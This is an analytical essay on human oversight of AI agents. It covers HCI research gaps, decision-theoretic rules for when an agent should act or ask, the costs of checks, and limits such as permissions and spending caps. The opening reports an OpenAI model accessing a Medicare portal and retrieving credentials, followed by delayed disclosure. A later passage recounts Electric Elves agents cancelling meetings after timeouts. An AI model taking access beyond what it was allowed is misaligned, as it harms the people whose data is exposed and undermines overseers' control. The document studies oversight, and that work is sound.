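The notice was an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released to parliament, reports that agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Earlier that month, about a week before OpenAI formally notified the government, the deputy prime minister had met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman.

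The notice still contained an error after a month of checking. It reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys, but OpenAI's later statement, which Gibson quotes, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. This weakens the case for waiting until the facts are certain. A short warning in August, followed by corrections, would have let the agency close the security hole and change any exposed credentials a month sooner.

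The four senses of responsibility apply differently here too. The model's actions and a weakness in the portal together caused the breach. OpenAI's staff did not foresee this particular break-in, but they chose to run an experimental model without the full set of safeguards used in public products, so it is hard to argue that there is a responsibility gap. On liability, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. OpenAI eventually answered for the breach in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on September 28, where it apologised for both the access and its handling of the response.

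OpenAI decided when to give that explanation. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, which cites Reuters, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they currently disclose such incidents at their own discretion. Both said they would welcome a duty to report them.

Australia plans to give companies a fixed period in which to tell those affected, according to Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, though the government has not decided how long. Companies that report in time could expect some protection from penalties. That protection is sensible, because OpenAI found the breach by searching its own old records, and a company that expects only punishment has less reason to search.

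The government is also considering an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone predicted the exact act, so the offence would be consistent with the main reply to Matthias.

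The shop depends on its suppliers for disclosure in the same way, on a smaller scale. Suppose the platform learns from another customer that its agent confuses people who share a name. The shop cannot see the platform's records, and the Maria who received $240 by mistake may never mention it. Until the platform warns the shop, the Maria who was owed the money is still waiting for it, and the clerk's name is the only one in the shop's log. If the contract required the platform to report such faults within, say, three days, the shop could search its past refunds for shared names and pay the people it still owed.

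## Why HCI research on system autonomy is still young

After the Lopez refund, the shop's owner might want to know how other businesses divide refund work between clerks and AI agents, and which arrangement lets the fewest mistakes through. Researchers could tell her very little about clerks who work alongside an agent for months. They know a good deal about pilots and plant operators, and something about programmers who check an agent's work for an hour.

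Researchers have studied system autonomy for decades, but HCI lacks evidence about general-purpose agents, which choose their own steps and can take over a whole job. Human factors researchers were already studying how people supervise automation when Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation" in 1983, and HCI researchers were building software agents when Maes and Shneiderman debated them in 1997.

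### What the reviews have counted

HCI researchers have studied recent AI. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (2025) surveys 258 papers related to language models that appeared over six years at CHI, the field's leading conference. But that total includes work on language models whether or not they act on their own.

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the question more directly. It covers studies from HCI conferences and journals in which real people worked with a fairly autonomous agent towards a shared goal. Of about 6,000 search results, 133 papers fit that description. They were published between 2007 and 2024, or roughly seven a year. Even in these papers, many of the systems only give advice.

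*How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, by a different team (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), found 86 studies of robots that use language models. It excluded studies of agents without a body, such as the refund agent.

The three totals show that HCI has plenty of research on related subjects. However, they may overlap, and none is a count of studies of people who delegate long tasks to a software agent.

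### Whose autonomy HCI studied

When HCI researchers wrote about autonomy, they often meant the user's. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) searched six publication venues for papers with "agency" or "autonomy" in their abstracts or keywords. Of the 207 papers they found, 161, published from 1990 to 2022, discussed human agency or autonomy. The largest group of these, 33 papers, concerned ageing and accessibility, such as how people with dementia can keep making their own choices. Another 32 concerned games, social media and entertainment, and 17 concerned work.

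This is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks, because Bennett and colleagues set out to review human autonomy and deliberately excluded other kinds. They dropped one paper on automatic braking in cars, for example, and another on parrots. Their search would also have missed papers that used the word "automation" but never "autonomy". The review therefore can't establish how much HCI research dealt with machine autonomy, though it does show what the word usually meant in the field.

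The 161 papers reviewed suggest that definitions of agency and autonomy were unsettled. Only 58 defined either term explicitly. Another 47 implied a meaning through related statements, and in 55 the meaning was unclear or inconsistent. One paper on a two-player game first tied agency to making decisions rather than carrying out orders, but later reported that the players who gave the orders wanted more agency in the action.

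The confusion matters for research on AI agents because people's sense of control can differ from the control they have. In two of the papers, a device stimulated people's muscles so that they responded to an event faster than they could have on their own. Delaying the stimulation slightly made people feel more strongly that the action was their own, although the device still caused it. A clerk who clicks "approve" 40 times a week may likewise feel in charge of refunds she can't properly judge. A researcher who measures that feeling and one who counts the bad refunds she stops could reach opposite conclusions about the same approval prompt.

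Bennett and colleagues also found several papers in which people felt less agency when they made the decisions but did not carry them out. Someone who supervises an AI agent is in roughly that position, so some of the older work on human autonomy is more relevant to AI than its topics suggest.

Xu more directly criticises HCI for coming late to AI. In his account, the field developed alongside the personal computer and mainly studied systems without AI, and the challenges of AI now go far beyond that research. In a table in the same chapter, citing his earlier work with Dainoff and others, he adds that human factors professionals failed to intervene early in the development of AI systems "in many cases". He doesn't count these cases, so the claim is an informed judgement from inside the field. It also concerns product development more than research, since specialists can't intervene early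 in a project if the company brings them in only at the end to refine the interface.

### Testing the explanations

**Capable agents are new.** Of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index, 24 came out or received major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. This alone is weak evidence, because any survey of current software will find recent release dates. Staufer and colleagues also report that more than twice as many papers mentioned "AI agent" or "agentic AI" in 2025 as in the previous five years combined, though some of that growth is fashion. Still, no researcher in 2021 could have bought an agent able to work through a shop's refund queue, and this is the simplest reason for the lack of studies. It does not explain why researchers seldom ran long studies of people using the agents that were available.

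**People simulated the computer.** In a Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden person writes responses that participants believe come from a computer. The method lets researchers test an interface before the technology works, but the hidden person makes human mistakes. Someone playing the refund agent would probably notice that a courier had changed its date format, so the study would not produce the error that cost the shop $3,600.

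Reliance on Wizard-of-Oz studies seems to be a minor cause today. Among the 86 robot studies, Wang and colleagues found 58 laboratory experiments, 17 field deployments and only eight Wizard-of-Oz studies. Researchers still use the method partly because language models are unreliable in front of participants. It may have been a bigger cause before language models, when a convincing conversational agent was harder to build, but a count of recent robot studies can't show whether this is true.

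**Experiments favoured one-off advice.** The evidence for this cause is much better. In their review of teaming, Wang and colleagues found that most experiments used controlled scenarios designed by the researchers, often taken from machine-learning tasks such as classification. A participant might see a defendant's record, read a program's estimate of the risk of reoffending, give her own estimate and go on to the next case. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the interview study of software developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues, similarly criticises existing research on oversight as either conceptual or focused on artificial checking tasks.

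Researchers have good reasons to run experiments on one-off advice, because they know the right answer to every case and can collect dozens of judgements in an hour. A job delegated to an agent may take half an hour and go wrong at any of thirty steps, and two participants who start with the same request may see different errors. But experiments on one-off advice leave out an agent's most distinctive feature, that it acts while the person does something else.

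Samples are small and sessions are short, and the short sessions are harder to overcome. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had only 12 people in each study and Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, but Anthropic paid 1,053 testers, so larger samples are possible. Of the oversight studies described so far, only the one by Faas and colleagues followed the same people for months, and it had just eight tutors. A long study costs more per person, so researchers tend to study either many people for an hour or a few people for a term.

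HCI researchers know how to study longer periods. In Bennett and colleagues' review, 77 of the 161 papers dealt with autonomy over days or years. But the field has mostly not yet applied that experience to agents.

**Benchmarks leave the user out.** *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 agent evaluation papers from January 2023 to April 2025.

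| What the evaluation included | Share of the 84 papers |
|---|---|
| Technical measures, such as task success or speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance, such as robustness or compliance | 53% |
| Human-centred measures, such as trust or usability | 30% |
| Economic measures, such as cost savings | 30% |
| Both technical and human-centred measures | 15% |
| Any measurement over time | 5% |

The figures are rough. The researchers searched for words such as "benchmark" and "metric", which would tend to turn up technical papers. Their breakdown also seems inconsistent, since human-centred measures appear in 34% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers, and the overall share of 30% should not be lower than both. But the imbalance is too large for these problems to explain. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) also criticises existing evaluations for leaving out usability, trust and user satisfaction,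 and in response it reports on how people fared when they were observed using commercial agents for the kinds of task that companies advertise.

A benchmark can measure how many refunds a shop's agent gets right, but not how many of its errors a clerk notices or how long she takes to notice them. HCI researchers can still measure those things, so benchmarks are at most an indirect reason the field is young. They reduce the demand for such studies because developers can compare their products without them. Researchers who want to measure people's experience also have fewer standard tools. According to Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, 72% of the technical measures referred to a formal benchmark, while only 18% of the human-centred ones used a validated instrument.

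**Models change faster than studies appear.** *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 HCI papers on AI and people's sense of self, came out in October, fifteen months after it stopped collecting papers on July 10, 2025. The robot review reached CHI about nine months after its search. The papers these reviews cover describe even older systems. The study of plans that He and colleagues published in 2025 used GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from the first months of ChatGPT.

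These are only examples, and preprints shorten the delay considerably. How much the delay matters depends on the finding. An agent's error rate can be out of date within months, but a finding about how people read a long list of similar requests should last longer, because the way people read does not change with each release. Long studies, which the field most needs, may be the worst affected. Nearly all the agents in the Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a researcher who follows a clerk using one for six months may find that a supplier has replaced the model halfway through.

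**Companies hold the usage data.** Dhanorkar and colleagues wanted to interview developers from many firms, but non-disclosure agreements, secrecy about work on agents and competition between companies made outsiders reluctant. As a result, 12 of the 17 participants came from the large technology company where the researchers worked. Anthropic, by contrast, could count its own users' approvals and alter a prompt in the middle of a session. Much of the best evidence on approval prompts therefore comes from a company that sells the product it studied.

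### What outsiders can learn about agents

The AI Agent Index measures how much companies disclose. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 kinds of information about each of 30 products as of December 31, 2025, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the products and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four products had a published safety document about the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

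The most autonomous agents were not the best documented. The five browser agents, which click and type on websites for their users, operated at levels 4 and 5 on the autonomy scale by Feng and colleagues. Some asked for approval before risky steps such as logging in or paying. But after sending a request to Perplexity's Comet or Browser Use's agent, users could not easily step in or redirect the agent until it finished. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, third-party testing or benchmark results for Comet, although Perplexity had published research on defending against hidden instructions in web pages.

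A company may run a test and keep good results private, so a missing document does not mean that it skipped the test. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products themselves, but they gave every developer four weeks to correct the entries. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments.

Secrecy about safety tests and secrecy about usage obstruct research in different ways. A researcher can still recruit 30 people to use the Comet browser and record when they try to interrupt it, but she cannot find out how often its ordinary users try, or whether they give up trying after a month. Seven of the 30 products publish the code of the framework that runs the agent, which helps with experiments because a researcher could add an approval step to one of these frameworks and compare it with the original. But the code does not show how customers used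 the product.

### Do older findings still apply?

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) argues that earlier research carries over to today's agents. If so, the shortage of new studies matters much less. The paper reviews 106 papers published since 2019 and draws 14 principles from them, such as telling users in advance what an agent can and cannot do, and letting them override it at any point.

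They anticipate the objection that many of the studies involved scripted agents with narrow abilities. They reply that the principles reflect the structure of the relationship between a person and an agent. Someone who delegates a task needs to know what to expect, how to take back control and what to do after a mistake, whether the agent follows a script or runs on a language model. They add that these needs become more urgent as agents become more capable, so people need a way to correct an agent that can pay out money even more than one that can only book meetings.

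This research is more persuasive about needs than about solutions. The principle that people and agents should share the work of repairing misunderstandings comes mainly from one study of conversational agents. In that study, people preferred that both sides learn from a failed phrase, rather than only the user or only the agent adapting. But a modern agent understands most phrasings. It is more likely to understand "refund M. Lopez" and pay the wrong M. Lopez, and the study offers little guidance on how a clerk and an agent should work together to fix that mistake.

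Another principle is that consistent behaviour matters more than accuracy, because people can learn to compensate for errors that follow a pattern. The main evidence comes from research on people working with an agent in real time, including in a game. Players can see a bad move as it happens and adjust, but a clerk who sees a believable but wrong delivery date has no sign that it is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues began their search in 2019 because they wanted recent work that was not reflected in earlier guidelines. They say that agents with long memories and shared control raise problems those guidelines do not fully cover, so changes in technology had already made some older advice incomplete.

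Three of the researchers tested the principles by rating nine current products against them on a scale from −2 to +2, spending about an hour and a half on each. ChatGPT averaged +1.14 and the companionship app Character.ai −0.36. The products did worst on preventing unhealthy dependency, at −1.22. These ratings suggest that the principles can be used to distinguish between products, but showing that the principles still work would require evidence that users of the higher-rated products make fewer mistakes or rely on them more sensibly.

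Researchers have tested a few older findings more directly on recent agents. In preliminary work with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users accepted plausible results without checking them thoroughly and realised this only afterwards. Their main experiment suggested the same, and both results closely match older research on automation bias.

Evidence about what people want to delegate is newer but less direct. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each area of life. People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. In their own words, many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept some involvement or the final say. But these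 answers are about imagined agents, and people who want the final say in a survey may still choose "Always Allow" once prompts start arriving, as most users in *Options, Not Clicks* did.

| Older finding | Evidence from recent agents | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| People accept plausible output that is wrong | Dissanayake and colleagues; Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Well, in short tasks |
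| Attention fades over repeated checks | Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Probably |
| People want to keep control of what they delegate | *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* | As a stated preference only |
| Supervisors lose the skills they no longer practise | Developers' accounts of feeling distant from their code | Open, without before-and-after measurements |
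| More automation makes failures harder to handle | No direct comparison of autonomy levels | Open |

The findings that have held up are those a researcher can test in an afternoon. The two open questions matter most for the shop, since the owner plans to keep both the agent and the clerk for years. She can reasonably assume that her clerk's skills will fade, because the mechanism is plausible and some practice takes little effort. She has less reason to trust estimates of how fast they will fade, since the published numbers come from other machines and other jobs.

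### An agenda for oversight research

Researchers have begun to organise around these gaps. Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *AI CHAOS!*, proposed a workshop on human oversight for CHI 2026 in Barcelona, following a seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl. They argue that the field still lacks clear concepts and methods for making oversight effective, and they list six questions:

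- How should AI systems communicate their reasoning, uncertainty and limits so that people can act on them?
- How can interfaces give overseers timely and safe opportunities to intervene?
- How can people form an accurate idea of a system's reliability without trusting it too much or too little?
- How can oversight support people's motivation, autonomy and job satisfaction?
- Who is responsible for oversight, and how can others see that?
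- How do power, governance and law affect the people involved?

The organisers planned two 90-minute sessions for about 50 people. Participants would present around ten real examples of good or bad oversight, sketch better designs in groups and then look for flaws in one another's sketches. The organisers intended to turn the results into general guidelines and a list of open problems for a blog post and a magazine article.

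The agenda is sensible and broader than most of the experiments so far. The fourth question is about the overseer's working life, which few studies have seriously considered besides the one with the university tutors. Khadar and colleagues also say that HCI researchers should decide whether human oversight is desirable in a given case before working out how to design it. The answer may be that a person should not be checking at all, as with emergency braking.

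However, the six questions are mostly about design, and a shortage of designs has not held the field back. The questions don't cover how researchers could follow overseers for a year or get usage data from companies that have little reason to share it. A group can sketch a better approval prompt in 25 minutes, but researchers would have to follow clerks for six months to learn whether they still read it by then.

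Researchers might find it easier to start with small businesses than with software companies. If a shop where an agent proposes refunds keeps its own records of what the agent proposed and what the clerk did, a researcher could compare the clerk's decisions in January with those in June without asking the agent's developer for usage data. The clerk would have to agree, and the shop would have to remove customers' names and addresses. The researcher would also need to note the date of every model update. Otherwise, if the clerk caught fewer mistakes in June, nobody could tell whether she had become less careful or the agent's mistakes had become harder to spot.

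## Where to set the limits on a system's autonomy

The shop's owner has to decide now what her refund agent may do alone. She cannot wait for a six-month study, so she has to use estimates she can correct later.

A system's autonomy is **appropriately bounded** when its freedom to act suits its performance, the task, the stakes and the people available to supervise it. A change in any of these can turn a good limit into a bad one. A rule that a clerk must approve refunds above $200 might work while she is at her desk but fail at 3 a.m., when she is not. It might also suit a shop that sells lamps but not one that sells medicines, where an email sent to the wrong person could reveal a customer's illness.

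An agent's accuracy alone cannot determine how much autonomy it should have. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and the researchers calculated how many cases a clinician would have to review for the agent and clinician together to succeed 76% of the time. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%, but GPT-5.4 needed review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%, presumably because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its mistakes. The calculation assumes a success rate for the reviewers, and less accurate reviewers would have to see more cases.

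### Too much freedom and too little

An agent with too much freedom makes decisions that a person should make, but limiting it too tightly leaves people with decisions it could safely handle. For example, a clerk who had to approve 1,000 requests a week at two minutes each would spend more than 33 hours on them.

Organisations probably notice too much freedom sooner than too little, because wrong payments show up in the accounts and needless approvals do not. But too little freedom can also lead to wrong payments, through approval fatigue. An owner who responds to one bad refund by adding 200 approval prompts a week may have less protection than before.

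### Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) offers a way to weigh the two errors. Horvitz, of Microsoft Research, wanted to combine the two approaches Shneiderman and Maes had debated. His test case was LookOut, a program that read the email a person had just opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

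The choice between acting and doing nothing has four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the user.

| | The user wants the action | The user does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts | u(act, wanted) | u(act, unwanted) |
| The system does nothing | u(nothing, wanted) | u(nothing, unwanted) |

Let g be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utilities are

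acting: g × u(act, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(act, unwanted)

doing nothing: g × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − g) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Horvitz finds the threshold by setting the two equal. Call the benefit of a wanted action B, which is u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), and the harm of an unwanted one C, which is u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Acting is then better when g × B is greater than (1 − g) × C, which means when g is above

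g* = C / (B + C)

For the refund agent, "wanted" can mean that the shop owes the customer the money. Suppose paying an owed refund at once saves the shop $10 in follow-up messages, and paying one it does not owe loses the full amount (all the shop's figures are invented). The threshold for paying is then 30/40, or 75%, for a $30 refund and 240/250, or 96%, for a $240 lamp. If the agent is 90% sure in both cases, it should pay the $30 refund and hold the one for the lamp.

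Asking is usually better than taking an unwanted action but worse than taking a wanted one immediately, so the system should ask when the probability that the action is wanted lies between two thresholds. If asking the clerk costs $1 and she always answers correctly, the agent should ask about a $30 refund when it is between 10% and about 97% sure. For the lamp, the upper threshold is 99.6%.

The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz observes that an interruption does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that inaction does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it could not work out a meeting's day and time, it opened the calendar at the most likely week.

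The rule depends on an accurate estimate of g, since an agent that is wrongly certain of everything will never ask. Horvitz collected data on when users wanted help but did not report testing whether the thresholds improved their work. LookOut's mistakes were also easy to correct, because it showed a draft appointment that the user could edit or close.

### When a check is worth its cost

A real clerk sometimes approves a refund that she should have refused. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, h the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss if nobody does, and c the cost of the check. The check is worthwhile when

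p × h × L > c

Suppose 2% of the large refunds are wrong, each wrong one loses $300, and a check takes $1 of the clerk's time. If she catches 90% of the errors, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $300, or $5.40. If she catches 14%, about the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, each check saves $0.84, less than the $1 it costs. She has to catch at least one error in six to cover the cost of the checks.

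The formula also gives the refund size above which approval is worthwhile, which is about $56 for the clerk with a 90% catch rate and about $357 for the clerk with a 14% catch rate. The $200 rule is therefore too loose for the first clerk and too strict for the second. The owner might do better to improve the approval prompt before changing the rule. If adding the order number and the customer's message raised the catch rate from 14% to 50%, each check on a $300 refund would save $3.

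Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Review is worthwhile when

q < 1 − r − c/L

where q is the chance that the software is right and r is the chance that the result is still wrong after review. Replacing q with 1 − p and r with p(1 − h) gives the first formula. Lonkar's version makes it easier to see that review can do harm, because r can include mistakes that the reviewer introduces. If the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong and 3% are wrong after the clerk has reviewed them, the shop should not want her checks even for free.

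### What the calculation leaves out

The simple formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the clerk also blocks 10% of the correct refunds, and each wrongly blocked refund costs the shop $10 in complaints and extra work. That adds 98 cents to the average cost of a check. The catch rate at which checks break even rises from about 17% to 33%, so a clerk who catches 90% of the errors is still well worth having.

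A check is also more of a burden when the reviewer is busy, because every extra minute keeps other work waiting. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay when it values a reviewer's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person, and proves that no policy that considers each task separately can always make the best choice. An agent may do well to ask early if it has other work to do while it waits. In 864 synthetic cases, the paper's method of coordinating the agents had an average cost 18% to 31% lower than three standard rules for when to ask. However, the paper assumes that the person's answers are always correct.

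Errors can also spread. If the agent wrongly records that a parcel arrived on time, later decisions about that customer may rely on the record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. With the paper's illustrative numbers, an agent should take 78% of its actions alone when the basic harm is about a third of the cost of a review, but only 8% when the harm is 80% of that cost. If errors did not spread, it should act alone every time in both cases. The model assumes that reviewed actions do no harm, which makes review look better than it is.

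**Rare catastrophes** are a more serious omission. Suppose one email in 100,000 gives a customer's address to a violent former partner. The shop could not measure such a low rate by testing, and any figure it chose for L would be arbitrary. Some frameworks therefore keep such risks out of an overall average. Lonkar sets a separate limit for each critical type of error, so a good overall score cannot make up for a bad result on one of them. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* puts an agent in its highest risk tier if it scores "high" on any one of twelve dimensions. This rule is crude. Full authority to carry out transactions counts as high, so a refund agent with a budget of $5 a week could land in the same tier as one that moves millions. But the rule is still better than averaging, because it flags risks like the leaked address that an average would hide.

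The formula also does not specify whose losses the owner must include in L. If she includes only the shop's financial losses, she will check too few emails, because most of the harm from a leaked address falls on the customer.

### When nobody answers

A system that has a rule for when to ask its user also needs a plan for when the user doesn't answer. Researchers at the University of Southern California learned this in 2000 with Electric Elves, a system that gave each of about ten colleagues a software agent called Friday. Friday could reschedule its user's meetings, order lunch and volunteer the user to give a talk. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes what went wrong. Adjustable autonomy means that a system changes how much it decides for itself as the situation changes.

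At first, Friday learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make and which to hand over. After handing one over, it waited indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. This helped, but four serious mistakes followed in daily use:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
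- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
- A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give, again after a time-out.

The time limit returned decisions to Friday precisely when its own rules had classed them as decisions for the user.

The researchers replaced it with planned sequences of transfers of control. Friday might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes if the user didn't answer, ask again, and decide alone only if there was still no reply. Postponing inconveniences everyone slightly but gives the user time to reply. To choose a sequence, the software weighed how good each party's decision was likely to be, how soon the user might answer, and how much harm waiting or changing the plan would do. It could postpone the same meeting at most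 three times.

Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months without repeating any of the four mistakes. The users were the researchers' own group, and nobody kept using the old version for comparison, so this is a case history rather than a controlled test. As a side effect, some users started arriving early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. In a later review, *Electric Elves*, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) explain that they had planned to study how agents coordinate with one another and had not expected adjustable autonomy, privacy and office etiquette to become research problems.

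The refund shop has the same problem on a Friday evening, when the clerk has gone home and a $240 request arrives. If the agent pays after five minutes of silence, the approval rule gives no protection outside office hours. If it waits, the customer hears nothing until Monday. The agent could instead hold the payment and email the customer that a person will decide on Monday.

### Comparing kinds of limit

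Approval is only one kind of bound, and the owner can combine it with others.

| Bound | Example at the shop | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can open only the order it is working on | Any harm that requires the missing access | Setup work, and some tasks the agent can no longer do |
| Spending cap | The agent can pay out $30,000 a week without approval | Losses above the cap | Customers wait for correct refunds once the agent reaches it |
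| Approval rule | The clerk approves refunds above $200 | The errors she recognises | Her time, and a delay for the customer |
| Time limit | The agent stops after ten minutes until the clerk restarts it | Long runs of the same error | Interrupted work |
| Undo period | Payments leave the account after an hour | Errors that somebody notices within the hour | Slower refunds for everyone |

Permissions and spending caps work even if nobody notices a mistake, so the owner should set them first. They reduce both the possible loss and the need for checks. They have to operate outside the model, where it cannot override them. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of payment agents under attack, recorded no unpermitted transfers in 69,297 cases with limits enforced this way. Isolating a system takes ongoing work, though. Anthropic describes sealed environments for its coding agent as safe but "high-maintenance",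 since somebody has to configure each new capability.

A cap can also be too high to help. If ordinary refunds come to $25,000 a week, a $30,000 cap would let the agent pay out $5,000 in mistaken refunds before it stopped. A separate cap for each courier would stop refunds based on the misread delivery dates much sooner.

A time limit would help with those dates only if the clerk looked at the results before restarting the agent. In ten minutes the agent could handle 200 requests and make 40 wrong payments, worth $1,200. An undo period also depends on somebody noticing the error, but it is still valuable because it makes a hard-to-reverse action easy to reverse. Safin and Balta recommend a similar technique, write staging, for public offices. For example, an agent can save a change as a draft or pending record so that an official can correct it before it takes effect.

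*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) suggests applying such rules in order, first blocking forbidden actions, then allowing low-risk ones, and finally sending the rest to a person. The shop could forbid emails to any address that is not on the order, allow refunds below $56 when the courier's website confirms the delay, and ask the clerk about everything else.

### Who should set the limits

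No single party has all the information needed to set the limits. The platform that sells the agent has the best data on how often the agent makes mistakes. The shop knows what a mistaken refund costs, and the clerk knows how long a check takes and which prompts she cannot judge.

Singapore's government gives much of the responsibility to the organisation that uses an agent. According to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), organisations should limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and define when a person must approve its actions. This is sensible because the organisation chooses the agent's task and can withdraw its permissions, but it needs the platform's error data to set the limits well.

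Individual users can set limits when they bear the consequences. LookOut's users could choose their own thresholds, and users of Electric Elves could forbid actions such as moving a meeting to lunchtime. A bad choice mostly inconvenienced them or their colleagues. When the refund clerk sets a bad limit, the shop and its customers bear most of the losses. One reasonable arrangement would let her tighten a limit immediately but require the owner's agreement to loosen it. If she tightens a limit unnecessarily, refunds arrive late, which is easier to fix than money sent to the wrong person.

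The people who set limits will also feel pressure to relax them when they are short of staff. Wang, Liu and Wang mention OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company whose customer-service agents follow escalation rules with thresholds it can adjust when staffing is tight. Relaxing the limits saves the company reviewers' time, which the formula seems to support when that time is scarce, but customers may suffer the extra errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer, with the option of pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. With only one clerk, the shop would do better to slow the agent down than to let more refunds through unchecked.

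### Can expected costs settle questions of rights?

Some decisions would be wrong even if they saved money. Suppose the agent finds that customers in one district make more false claims, and starts refusing all their small refunds. The shop might save money even after paying for the complaints, but it would be treating honest customers as cheats because of where they live. Adding a penalty for unfairness to the formula would not rule out such decisions, because a large enough saving would outweigh any finite penalty.

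Safin and Balta point out that data-protection law, the EU AI Act and organisations' own security policies can restrict what an agent may access and reserve certain decisions for people. They also cite Diebel and colleagues, who found that people considered decisions delegated entirely to AI less fair than decisions in which a human took part. This suggests that people care about how an organisation reaches a decision as well as whether the decision is correct, although a decision that seems unfair has not necessarily violated anyone's rights.

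Expected cost cannot be the only test, as the objection says, but calculating it still helps divide the clerk's limited time among the actions that the shop may legitimately automate. In Electric Elves, the users' prohibitions first ruled out some actions, whatever their benefits, and the software then looked for the best plan among the rest. The shop could likewise forbid refusals based on a customer's address before it calculates which refunds to check.

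A right to a human decision is harder to satisfy, because an approval prompt can make a person formally responsible for a decision that the agent effectively made. If a customer has that right, the clerk needs the full file, enough time to read it and the power to overrule the agent, even when her review costs more than it saves.

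## How to measure whether autonomy is appropriately bounded

A clerk who has the full file, enough time and the power to overrule the agent may still approve whatever it proposes. The shop's owner therefore has to measure what the agent and the clerk do to find out whether her limits work. She has to choose the measures herself, since Lassiter and Bent found no standard repository of methods for evaluating agents' characteristics.

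How much an agent does alone is the easiest thing to measure. To learn whether that amount is right, researchers need tests with known correct answers.

### How much autonomy people give their agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the coding agent Claude Code and with the interface other companies use to access Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, it measures the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts.

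The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed, but the longest turns grew. The length that one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out, so better models are probably not the whole explanation. Users may also have come to trust the agent more, or given it more ambitious work.

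People changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

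That is plausible, but the figures have other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who disliked working this way may have given up long before their 750th session. Interruptions also aren't always a sign of oversight. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much.

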